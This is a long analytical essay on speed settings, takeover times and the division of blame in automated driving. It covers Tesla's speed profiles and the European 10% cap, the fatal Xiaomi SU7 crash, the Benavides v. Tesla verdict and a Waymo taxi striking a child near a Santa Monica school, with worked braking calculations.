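On 6 October 2026, Germany's transport minister announced that he had agreed a maximum speed margin of 10% with Tesla and would support EU-wide approval, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). RDW approved the change on 3 November, as Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026) also reported. The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default, though RDW did not specify which ones. In Europe, Tesla also replaced the name Full Self-Driving, which the German government had called somewhat misleading, with Tesla Assisted Driving.

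| | United States, version 14 | Europe, original Dutch approval | Europe, after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the driver sets | One of five profiles | A percentage above the limit | A percentage above the limit |
| Highest setting | Mad Max, with no published figure | 50% | 10% |
| Who fixed the maximum | Tesla | Tesla, with RDW's approval | Tesla, after an agreement with Germany and with RDW's approval |

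The difference matters most on slow streets. Suppose a child steps out 17.5 metres ahead of the car, and the car starts braking 1.5 seconds later, slowing at 7 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h it just stops in time. At 33 km/h it hits her at about 20 km/h. At 45 km/h it reaches her before it has begun to brake. If the software reacts faster, the car can stop for a child who is closer, but a higher speed still makes any impact worse. Driving at 45 km/h instead of 30 km/h saves 40 seconds per kilometre.

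Resetting the margin to zero may matter as much as the cap. A European driver who wants to exceed the limit has to choose to on each trip, while an American driver can choose a fast profile once and not have to choose again. The rule resembles the one for speed assistance, which switches back on whenever the car starts.

Nine other EU countries accept the Dutch approval, so the same ceiling applies in all ten. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December 2026 as a possible date for the vote. In its earlier *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the council asked RDW to publish the evidence behind its claim that FSD improves safety. It particularly wanted evidence of benefits beyond those of the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems that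 EU cars must already have.

### Should users choose the ethics?

Philosophers and lawyers were debating user-chosen ethics before Tesla gave its drivers five profiles. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed a knob for setting how an automated car would act in an unavoidable crash. The altruistic setting at one end would favour people outside the car, the egoistic setting at the other would favour its occupants, and the middle setting would treat everyone's life as equally important. The user would make this moral choice, and the manufacturer would have to make sure the knob worked.

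This proposal is attractive because it treats the user more like a human driver. A driver who swerves to save herself makes her own decision in an emergency, and the law may excuse her. An engineer who programs every car to save its occupants decides for thousands of strangers while in no danger himself. Contissa and his colleagues thought a knob could return the choice, and responsibility for it, to the person in the car.

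The knob can be applied to ordinary speed as well as to crashes. In the 20 km motorway example, at the higher assumed death rate, the driver who chose 110 gained 40 cents' worth of time for 32 cents of risk to herself and 32 cents to other people. If she gives harm to others a weight *w* compared with harm to herself, she will choose 110 when

40 > 32 + 32*w*,

which means when *w* is less than 0.25. Setting the car to 110 therefore makes sense, on these figures, only if she counts a stranger's death as less than a quarter as bad as her own.

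The ethical knob's egoistic setting puts the occupant's safety ahead of other people's, but Tesla's Mad Max profile probably makes the trip more dangerous for the occupant too. Because she shares the danger, choosing this fast profile is a little less selfish than it first appears. But the benefit is also harder to weigh against somebody's life, because she gains time and doesn't need Mad Max to survive.

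She also cannot see the weight she has chosen. The settings on Contissa and his colleagues' knob have stated moral meanings, whereas "Hurry" means only that the car goes faster and changes lanes more. If letting users choose is meant to make them responsible, the manufacturer should at least tell them how far above the speed limit each profile can go and whether crash rates differ between profiles.

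Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller rejected personal settings in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They argued that even well-meaning people would choose selfish cars if they feared that everyone else would. This would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. A government could avoid this by requiring all cars to use one setting that minimises overall harm, and people would have a self-interested reason to agree to it.

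Gogoll and Müller were considering unavoidable crashes, but the same problem appears in the motorway figures. The table assumes that every driver makes the same trip and shares the added risk in the same way. It shows one driver's gain or loss compared with everyone driving at 100.

| Her speed | Everyone else drives at 100 | Everyone else drives at 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 0 | Loses 32 cents |
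| 110 km/h | Gains 8 cents | Loses 24 cents |

She is 8 cents better off at 110 whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, everyone loses 24 cents, and they would all have done better under a rule that kept them at 100.

The result depends on the road. At the lower assumed death rate, the time saved by driving at 110 is worth more than the full added risk, so drivers as a group gain from the higher speed and, on this argument, have no reason to accept a mandatory lower one. But the argument leaves out the child beside the road, who doesn't drive. A mandatory setting could still be right to protect her, even where every driver would vote against it.

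A mandatory setting doesn't have to remove all choice. People reasonably differ over how briskly a car should accelerate and how long they are willing to spend in the slow lane. The European rule allows for those preferences while limiting the choice that most plainly endangers other people. Its 10% margin still lets the car break the law, and a stricter regulator would have chosen zero, but the rule is much closer to Gogoll and Müller's position than Mad Max is.

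The strongest practical objection to mandatory settings comes from *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. They ran six online surveys with 1,928 Americans in 2015. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When only one pedestrian would be saved, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger. People generally wanted others to buy cars that would minimise deaths, but preferred to have a car that would protect its occupants themselves.

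They also disliked the idea of a law imposing the setting they had praised. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without a law requiring the car to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Bonnefon and his colleagues warned that such a law could therefore lead to more deaths if it delayed the adoption of cars that were safer overall.

The survey respondents were answering imaginary dilemmas and had almost certainly never ridden in an automated car, and it is easier to say you wouldn't buy a car than to actually turn one down. The surveys also concerned cars that might kill their own passengers. A speed cap is a much smaller sacrifice for a buyer, and it makes her safer. Tesla's drivers could still respond to a cap by switching FSD off and speeding manually, just as drivers in the British trials overrode their speed limiters. If FSD is safer than manual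 driving, some of the cap's benefit would then be lost. Regulators could check whether this happens by comparing how much European drivers use FSD before and after November 2026.

### When nobody is at the wheel

Tesla also runs robotaxis, which have no driver to choose a profile or slow down when the software goes too fast. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition claiming that these cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Investigation DP26010* (2026), opened on 9 October to assess the petition, covers about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles.

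The evidence so far is thin. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA lists four incidents, one from a complaint and three from social media. There were no reported crashes or injuries. UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* reports that videos from the launch of the service in Austin in June 2025 also showed cars exceeding the posted limit. But NHTSA has not confirmed any of the claims about school zones. It has 120 days from receiving the petition, until about 21 January 2027, to grant or deny it, and will open a defect investigation only if it grants it.

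Tesla's European test drives included 652 tests in school zones, and FSD passed 649 of them. This is only mildly reassuring, because a trained driver decided when to intervene and might have let the car go slightly too fast. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who sees children ahead can't take over as the test driver could.

A robotaxi has no driver, so NHTSA's statement about the human behind the wheel does not apply. The passenger is no more responsible for the speed than a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Tesla designs the software and runs the service, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible if the car speeds past a school. Responsibility is easier to assign here than with Mad Max, where the driver and the manufacturer can each blame the other.

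The prisoner's dilemma between individual drivers also disappears, because one company can give its whole fleet the same setting. But that setting is not mandatory in Gogoll and Müller's sense, since the company chooses it rather than the public. Tesla would have a financial incentive to favor speed, because a robotaxi that finishes its trips sooner can carry more paying passengers in a day, while the children outside the school would share the risk without being customers. A mistake in the setting would also affect every car in the fleet, not only the cars of people who like to hurry.

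If the videos are accurate, Tesla's response should depend on why the cars were speeding. School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours or while a light is flashing, so the cars might not have recognised that the lower limit was in force. Tesla would then need to improve its detection, and should make the cars slow down near schools whenever it is unclear which limit applies. Alternatively, the cars might have detected the limit and exceeded it to keep pace with other traffic. In that case the software would be working as Tesla intended, and Tesla would have to defend that trade-off. Checking the logs for the limit each car had detected when it passed the school should show which of these happened.

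## Taking back control: the Xiaomi crash and the duty to supervise

Unlike a passenger in a Cybercab, a driver in a Level 2 car can take over when the software makes a mistake, and has a duty to, but she may have very little time. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, about two seconds after warning its driver of an obstacle. All three people in the car died.

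### The last seventeen minutes

The three young women were driving from Hubei province to Anhui to sit an exam. Their car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), Xiaomi's driver-assistance system for motorways. Roadworks had closed part of the expressway, and barriers diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway.

Xiaomi published a timeline three days later, which Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reproduced.

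| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA came on, with the car at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car gave a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car told the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver took over, steered left and pressed the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | She steered slightly right and pressed the brake pedal to 38% |
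| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The timeline puts the impact two to four seconds after the warning. *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), a Chinese newspaper report, says the car was about 64 metres from the obstacle when it gave the warning. At 116 km/h, a car covers that distance in two seconds, so two seconds is more likely than four, unless the newspaper calculated the distance from the time.

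All of this is Xiaomi's own preliminary data, and the company had not yet been able to examine the car. The car's owner, who was engaged to one of the women, said he was sceptical of Xiaomi's account. Independent evidence may never appear, because Chinese accident reports are not usually public, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, which covers a later SU7 crash. The car in Anhui also caught fire, and people who said they were relatives claimed that the doors would not open. Xiaomi said it could not yet tell whether the doors would have opened.

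### Could anyone have stopped in time?

*我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (上观新闻, 2025) reports that the driver's mother asked who could react within two seconds. The driver apparently took over about one second after the warning, but that was too late to prevent the crash.

Suppose the car was 64 metres from the barrier and could slow at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier examples. A driver who takes one second to react travels half that distance before braking. Even if she then brakes as hard as possible, she hits the barrier at about 88 km/h. With excellent brakes and tyres, the car might slow at 10 metres per second squared, but she would still hit the barrier at about 72 km/h.

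The car itself could have started braking sooner. If it had braked at full force when it gave the warning, it would have hit the barrier at 43 km/h with ordinary braking performance, or stopped after 52 metres with excellent performance. At that distance, only the software could have reacted fast enough to prevent the crash by braking. The driver might have avoided the barrier by steering, but would have had to find a clear path through the roadworks in the dark.

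The SU7's automatic emergency braking worked at up to 135 km/h. Xiaomi said the system detects cars, pedestrians and two-wheelers but does not respond to traffic cones, water barriers, rocks or animals (Zhang, 2025, *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire*). It added that similar systems from other makers have the same limits. Ignoring cones avoids some false braking, but in this crash NOA had already recognised an obstacle in the road and started to slow down, so the car had information that could have justified much harder braking.

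The calculation leaves out what the driver could have done before the warning. At Level 2 she should watch the road throughout, and someone who was watching might have seen signs, cones or lights well before the car was 64 metres from the barrier. The two warnings about her attention are weak evidence that she was not watching, because they came about 16 and 8 minutes before the crash. Her quick response suggests she was at least fairly alert at the end.

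Knowing how the system fails also makes it easier to take over in time. 上观新闻 describes a professional tester, Kang Lin, who saw a road sign and guessed his car would misread it. He already had his foot on the accelerator when the car braked needlessly, and he cancelled the braking almost at once. Few owners have tested nearly every system on the market, as he has.

### How long people take to take over

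Researchers usually measure takeover times in a driving simulator. The car drives itself, an alarm sounds, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to steer or brake.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers took to take over at 70 mph (113 km/h) when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had only been monitoring the car and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest driver took nearly 26 seconds. A designer who allows only the median time leaves half of all drivers with too little.

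In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone. In *"Take Over!"*, Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. With five seconds, drivers decided sooner, but their reactions were generally worse.

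Most simulator drivers also know that the experimenters want to see them take over, while a real driver may go months without a serious warning. So takeover times on the road could well be longer.

### What Regulation 157 requires

At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road, so the system has to allow time for her attention to return. The main international rule is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and in some cases change lanes, on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h.

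When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". It must keep driving while it waits, and must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system brings the car to a stop and switches on the hazard lights. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins this stop, but it may begin at once if the car or the system has a severe failure.

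The stop should be gentle, at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 116 km/h takes another eight seconds and 130 metres. The table compares these times with Xiaomi's warning and the simulator results, all at 116 km/h.

| | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's warning to impact | 2 seconds | 64 m |
| Median takeover, monitoring | 4.6 seconds | 148 m |
| Median takeover, reading | 6.1 seconds | 197 m |
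| Regulation 157, before the car starts to stop by itself | 10 seconds | 322 m |
| Regulation 157, until the car has stopped | 18 seconds | 452 m |

The driver is guaranteed at least ten seconds before she reaches the danger only for an event the system knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway. For such an event, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop first if she does nothing, which at 116 km/h means about 450 metres ahead. But the regulation lists road construction as an unplanned event, for which the demand need only come "upon detection". A closure already on the car's map would arguably count as planned.

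So a Level 3 car might also not detect a barrier until it was 64 metres away, but it could not leave the emergency to the driver. Regulation 157 requires the system to handle an imminent collision itself, with full braking if necessary, and to avoid any crash that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A separate rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers driver assistance systems.

Regulation 157 also requires the system to check that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or moving her head. If it hasn't, it must warn her, and if she doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must prompt her to take over. The car's own screens must stop showing films or games as soon as the system prompts her.

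Level 3 cars are still rare. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022 and later won approval to run it at up to 95 km/h, but left it out of the updated S-Class in early 2026. In December 2025 China approved its first two Level 3 models, one from Changan for traffic at up to 50 km/h and one from Arcfox for up to 80 km/h. These low limits reduce how far a car travels while its driver takes over. In ten seconds, a car covers 222 metres at 80 km/h and 139 metres at 50 km/h. The limits also make the feature less useful to drivers in a hurry, which may be one reason so few carmakers sell it.

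### China's response

In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 standard SU7s, close to a third of the SU7s Xiaomi had delivered. *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* (Wu, 2025) reports the regulator's finding that NOA had defects in recognising, warning about and handling certain extreme situations. If the driver did not step in promptly, a crash became more likely. Xiaomi fixed the cars with a software update.

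The finding matters for responsibility because, under it, a poor warning counts as a defect in the car, even though the driver has a duty to supervise. It doesn't show that the defect caused the deaths in Anhui.

Two days before the recall, China's industry ministry had published a draft safety standard for driver assistance. One of its tests places the car on a motorway with roadworks, much like those in Anhui. This is a good idea, but carmakers can tune software to pass a known layout, and real roadworks vary widely. Caixin Global (2025) also reported proposed penalties for carmakers that mislead buyers about driver assistance.

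These measures did not settle who is at fault when a driver responds too late. Industry experts told 南方都市报 (*小米SU7事故后*, 2025) that the driver remains responsible at Level 2, but that Chinese rules did not cover how to divide responsibility if the system asks the driver to take over and she does not respond in time.

### Relying on the driver

A carmaker whose system sometimes misses a barrier has several ways to reduce the danger. It can fit better sensors, which cost more. Xiaomi fitted lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, to more expensive versions of the SU7 but not to the standard one. The carmaker can also warn the driver earlier, on weaker evidence, and accept more false alarms, or it can make the car slow down.

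If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a warning 64 metres before an obstacle leaves enough room to stop only at speeds up to 76 km/h. Driving 20 km at that speed instead of 116 km/h would add nearly five and a half minutes. No customer would accept that delay on an open motorway, but a car that slowed down only where signs, cones or its map suggested roadworks would lose a few seconds.

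Relying on the driver is the easiest option because it requires no new sensor or lower speed. But it shifts risk to a person whom the system has made less attentive by giving her nothing to do for most of the trip.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they can, and leave people to watch the machine and handle whatever it cannot. Those people watch poorly, as the Uber operator did, and they also get less practice for the difficult moments.

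A driver who pays less attention as the software improves can cancel out the improvement. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 km and its driver catches 99% of them, so she misses one every 100,000 km. Engineers then cut the mistakes to one every 10,000 km, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%. She still misses one every 100,000 km, although the software is ten times better. If she caught 95%, she would miss one every 200,000 km, so the benefit of the better software depends on how much her attention falls.

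A carmaker could reply that by switching the system on, the driver agreed to watch the road in return for an easier trip. That seems fair as long as an ordinary person can do what she agreed to. But it is unfair to hold her to it if the car gives no sign of trouble until it is too late to stop and she could not have seen the danger herself. A road worker behind the barrier is also at risk, and made no such agreement.

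Carmakers therefore have a duty to help the driver stay attentive. Xiaomi's published timeline lists two warnings about attention in 17 minutes, and the car was still doing 116 km/h at the end. Lew (2025), in *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash*, noted a wider concern that drivers trust such systems too much. A stricter system would slow the car or end the assistance when the driver ignores its warnings. Many drivers would find this irritating, and some might switch to a rival's more permissive system.

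### Warning that the cameras cannot see

A car can warn of an obstacle only once its sensors detect it, but it could warn much sooner that the sensors are failing, since it can detect fog before it reaches anything in the fog.

An American investigation, EA26002, centres on whether Tesla's cars do this in time. NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The investigation has since become an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. FSD relies on cameras, so glare or dust can hide a pedestrian from the software even when no part of the car is broken.

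As with emergency braking, Tesla has to choose between false alarms and missed hazards. If the system waits until the cameras can detect almost nothing, the driver takes over in the worst conditions, perhaps with the sun in her eyes. It could instead warn her early and slow down while she looks up, which would give her and the system more time to detect what is ahead. A Level 2 driver should have noticed the fog herself, but she may not know how much worse the cameras work in it than her eyes do unless Tesla tells her.

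### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that people often blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system over which the operator had only limited control. She compared the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

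One of Elish's two main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they rarely did. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice, and they had to take over just when it was hardest to understand what was happening. The other case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although the control room had given them misleading information about a stuck valve.

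The Uber operator in Tempe partly fits this description, since she was the only person a court convicted. The Xiaomi driver may fit it better. If people blame her because she had control for the last second of the drive, they are blaming her for a crash that braking could no longer prevent.

"Crumple zone" describes blame that lands on the wrong person, but the term does not by itself identify the right one. A driver who climbs into the back seat and a driver who misses a warning by half a second would both say the system let them down. It helps to ask when an attentive person would first have noticed the danger, and whether she could then have avoided it. In Tempe she would have had two to four seconds. In Anhui the answer depends on how visible the roadworks were, which Xiaomi's timeline does not show.

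### Whom do people blame?

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people assign blame. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who watched and could step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

In some stories, only one of the two drivers made a mistake. For example, the primary driver was going to miss the pedestrian, but the secondary driver intervened and steered into her. Participants put more blame on whichever driver made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other stories, the primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. When a person and a machine shared control and both were at fault, participants blamed the machine less.

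Awad and his colleagues concluded that juries may be too lenient with faulty software if they set the standards for shared control, so legislators may need to set them instead. This goes somewhat beyond what the study tested, since participants read short descriptions and rated blame, while jurors spend weeks hearing evidence about how a company designed and advertised its car. Still, it is a reason to worry about the Anhui case, where the driver's mistake, if she made one, is much easier to imagine than a flaw in how the software detects barriers.

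### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide the blame for a real crash of this kind. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, an older Level 2 system, in Key Largo. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

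Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* described the underlying question as how far a company must go to make its product foolproof. Tesla had warned drivers to pay attention, but it had also released a video in 2016 saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let people use it on roads like McGee's. Tesla answered that McGee was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

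The jury gave its verdict on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury held McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

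The percentages fit the experiments, since the jury blamed the driver about twice as much as the company. The punitive damages fit less well, since jurors who thought McGee mainly responsible still wanted to punish Tesla for its own conduct. Those two views are compatible because compensation divides a loss among those who caused it, while punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved.

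In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Several groups have supported Tesla there. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not face a $200 million punishment for a crash that was mainly the driver's fault. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* also asks for a reversal. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would reduce Tesla's total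 bill to a little over $170 million. The states say that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation. Such damages may do so, but they also give a company a reason to restrict where drivers can use a system and to describe it accurately.

The two sides still disagree about what McGee's mistake proves. In September the plaintiffs said that Tesla had misled him about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car had contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was again asking the court to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Both could be right, because a driver who believes that his car will stop for a red light is more likely to look for his phone, even though doing so is still reckless.

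Most such cases are never resolved in public. Tesla won a trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in California in 2023, but it has settled several lawsuits since the Florida verdict. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes one of these settlements, over a crash in which a Model S travelling at about 70 mph hit a fire engine stopped across a motorway lane, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. The settlement terms are confidential, so other carmakers and drivers learn little from the case.

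### When the driver overrides the car

Investigators found that the driver in a 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, had pressed the accelerator, which shows why it is risky to assume that the software is to blame. The Xiaomi driver may have failed to correct the system's mistake, but a driver who presses the accelerator is giving the car her own instruction. It would usually be wrong to say that she is taking the blame for somebody else's failure.

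A driver who presses the accelerator is not always solely to blame. According to Tesla, McGee's foot was on the accelerator too, but the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. A driver might press the pedal by mistake, or press it to go faster while still expecting the car to brake for obstacles. The carmaker shares some of the blame if it encouraged that expectation, but very little if the driver wanted to go faster and knew the car wouldn't brake for obstacles.

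To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know who or what was controlling the car at each moment. Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to carry a recorder that shows how the system and the driver interacted. One expert told 南方都市报 that makers of cars like the SU7 should have to upload data on emergency braking and takeovers in real time to an independent third party. A bereaved family would then not have to rely on the carmaker's account of the last two seconds.

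## A Waymo car and a child in Santa Monica: how slow is careful enough

A Level 4 car has no driver, so the company that designs and runs it decides how fast it passes a school and cannot share the blame with a driver. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, while parents were dropping off their children. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

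The taxi had just let a passenger out at a stop sign in front of the school, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It then turned left, empty, into 24th Street. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at the junction it had just left. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, went round to the front and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

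Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the company's software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that hard braking cut the taxi's speed to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB gives no impact speed, so that figure is Waymo's own.

NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. Its notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to the notice, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, which had video from the school and the taxi, later placed her in the queue. In both accounts, she came out from behind a stationary SUV.

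By September 2026 the NTSB had published only this preliminary account, which does not state a probable cause. NHTSA's notice lists the questions the agency wants to answer and makes no finding about the taxi's behaviour.

### Which speed limit applied

The taxi hit the girl in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a stricter school zone with a 15 mph limit. The taxi was therefore 8 mph under the limit when it began to brake, unless it braked much earlier than Waymo's figures suggest.

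Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argued that the taxi was probably speeding moments before the crash. This is possible. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the figure used in earlier examples, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres. The taxi would then have started braking about 8.6 metres beyond the 15 mph zone, about a second after leaving it.

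But the taxi had also just turned out of a junction and may still have been speeding up. A gentle acceleration of about 0.75 metres per second squared would have taken it from 15 mph as it left the 15 mph zone to 17 mph when it braked. The NTSB has not published its speed inside the zone. Newton also wrote that the NTSB had concluded the taxi did not behave recklessly, but the preliminary account contains no such conclusion.

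The taxi's earlier speed also matters because it could show whether Waymo's software was already using some caution before the girl stepped out. The taxi may have been holding 17 mph because of the queue and the school, or it may have still been speeding up to 25 mph. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars determine the limit in a school zone, and requested video from 30 seconds before contact, along with the taxi's speed and planned path. Those records should show which it was, but the public copy of Waymo's reply leaves the answers blank.

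### Two miles an hour

Braking at a given rate over a given distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever its starting speed. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, which took off 17² − 6² = 253, in mph squared. The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so the same braking would have stopped a car going 15.9 mph just as it reached the girl, and a car going 15 mph before it reached her.

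This assumes that the slower car starts braking at the same place and brakes equally hard. Waymo's figures are also approximate. If the taxi was doing 16.5 mph, the highest speed from which it could have stopped in time falls to 15.4 mph. If it hit her at less than 6 mph, that maximum rises a little. A car doing 15 mph would stop in time in either case.

The calculation slightly understates the benefit of going slower. A slower taxi would have covered less distance while its software reacted, so it would have started braking further from the girl. She would also have had more time to get out of the way. She came from the taxi's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width.

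Still, this doesn't make 15 mph a safe speed in general. If the girl had stepped out a metre closer, a car doing 15 mph would have hit her too.

### An attentive human at 14 mph

Waymo defended the taxi in a statement, saying a "peer-reviewed model" shows that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model, but *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that it was the company's older one, which Waymo calls NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict.

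*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses the model driver. Researchers fitted the model's reaction times to records of real drivers who were looking at the road when something surprising happened. The reaction time depends on how quickly the surprise unfolds, so the model driver responds sooner to a child who darts out than to a car that drifts slowly across a lane. The researchers then simulate braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keep whichever turns out best, although a real driver has to choose without knowing the results.

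This is a demanding test of reactions. Kusano and colleagues point out that no human population drives this well, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. Waymo also sets a shorter reaction time when the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist. It counts a simulated collision as serious if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 1.5% for a child or 10% for an adult pedestrian.

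Waymo's software does well on this test. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes. In the 16 conflicts that the software entered, it removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for the model driver. Waymo's own researchers ran the simulations, but the results support the claim that the software reacts faster than an attentive person.

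Waymo's statement does not give the speed at which the model driver approached the girl, though "in this same situation" most naturally means 17 mph. A result from Kusano and colleagues hints that the model driver is indeed given the car's approach. When a new version of the software began slowing for crossing pedestrians instead of passing close by them, the model driver's evasive action also came at a different moment.

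If the human driver also starts at 17 mph, brakes as hard as the taxi and hits the girl at 14 mph, they brake for 1.3 metres instead of the taxi's 3.6, which means they reacted about 0.3 seconds later. The table shows how much this delay matters at different speeds. It assumes that the taxi started braking 0.5 seconds after the girl came into view, and the human after 0.8 seconds. The taxi's reaction time implies that she was 7.4 metres away when she came into view.

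| Speed on approach | With the taxi's reactions | With the attentive human's reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 22 mph | Hits her at 25 mph, before braking |
| 20 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at just under 20 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.8 m short | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops 2.1 m short | Stops 0.3 m short |

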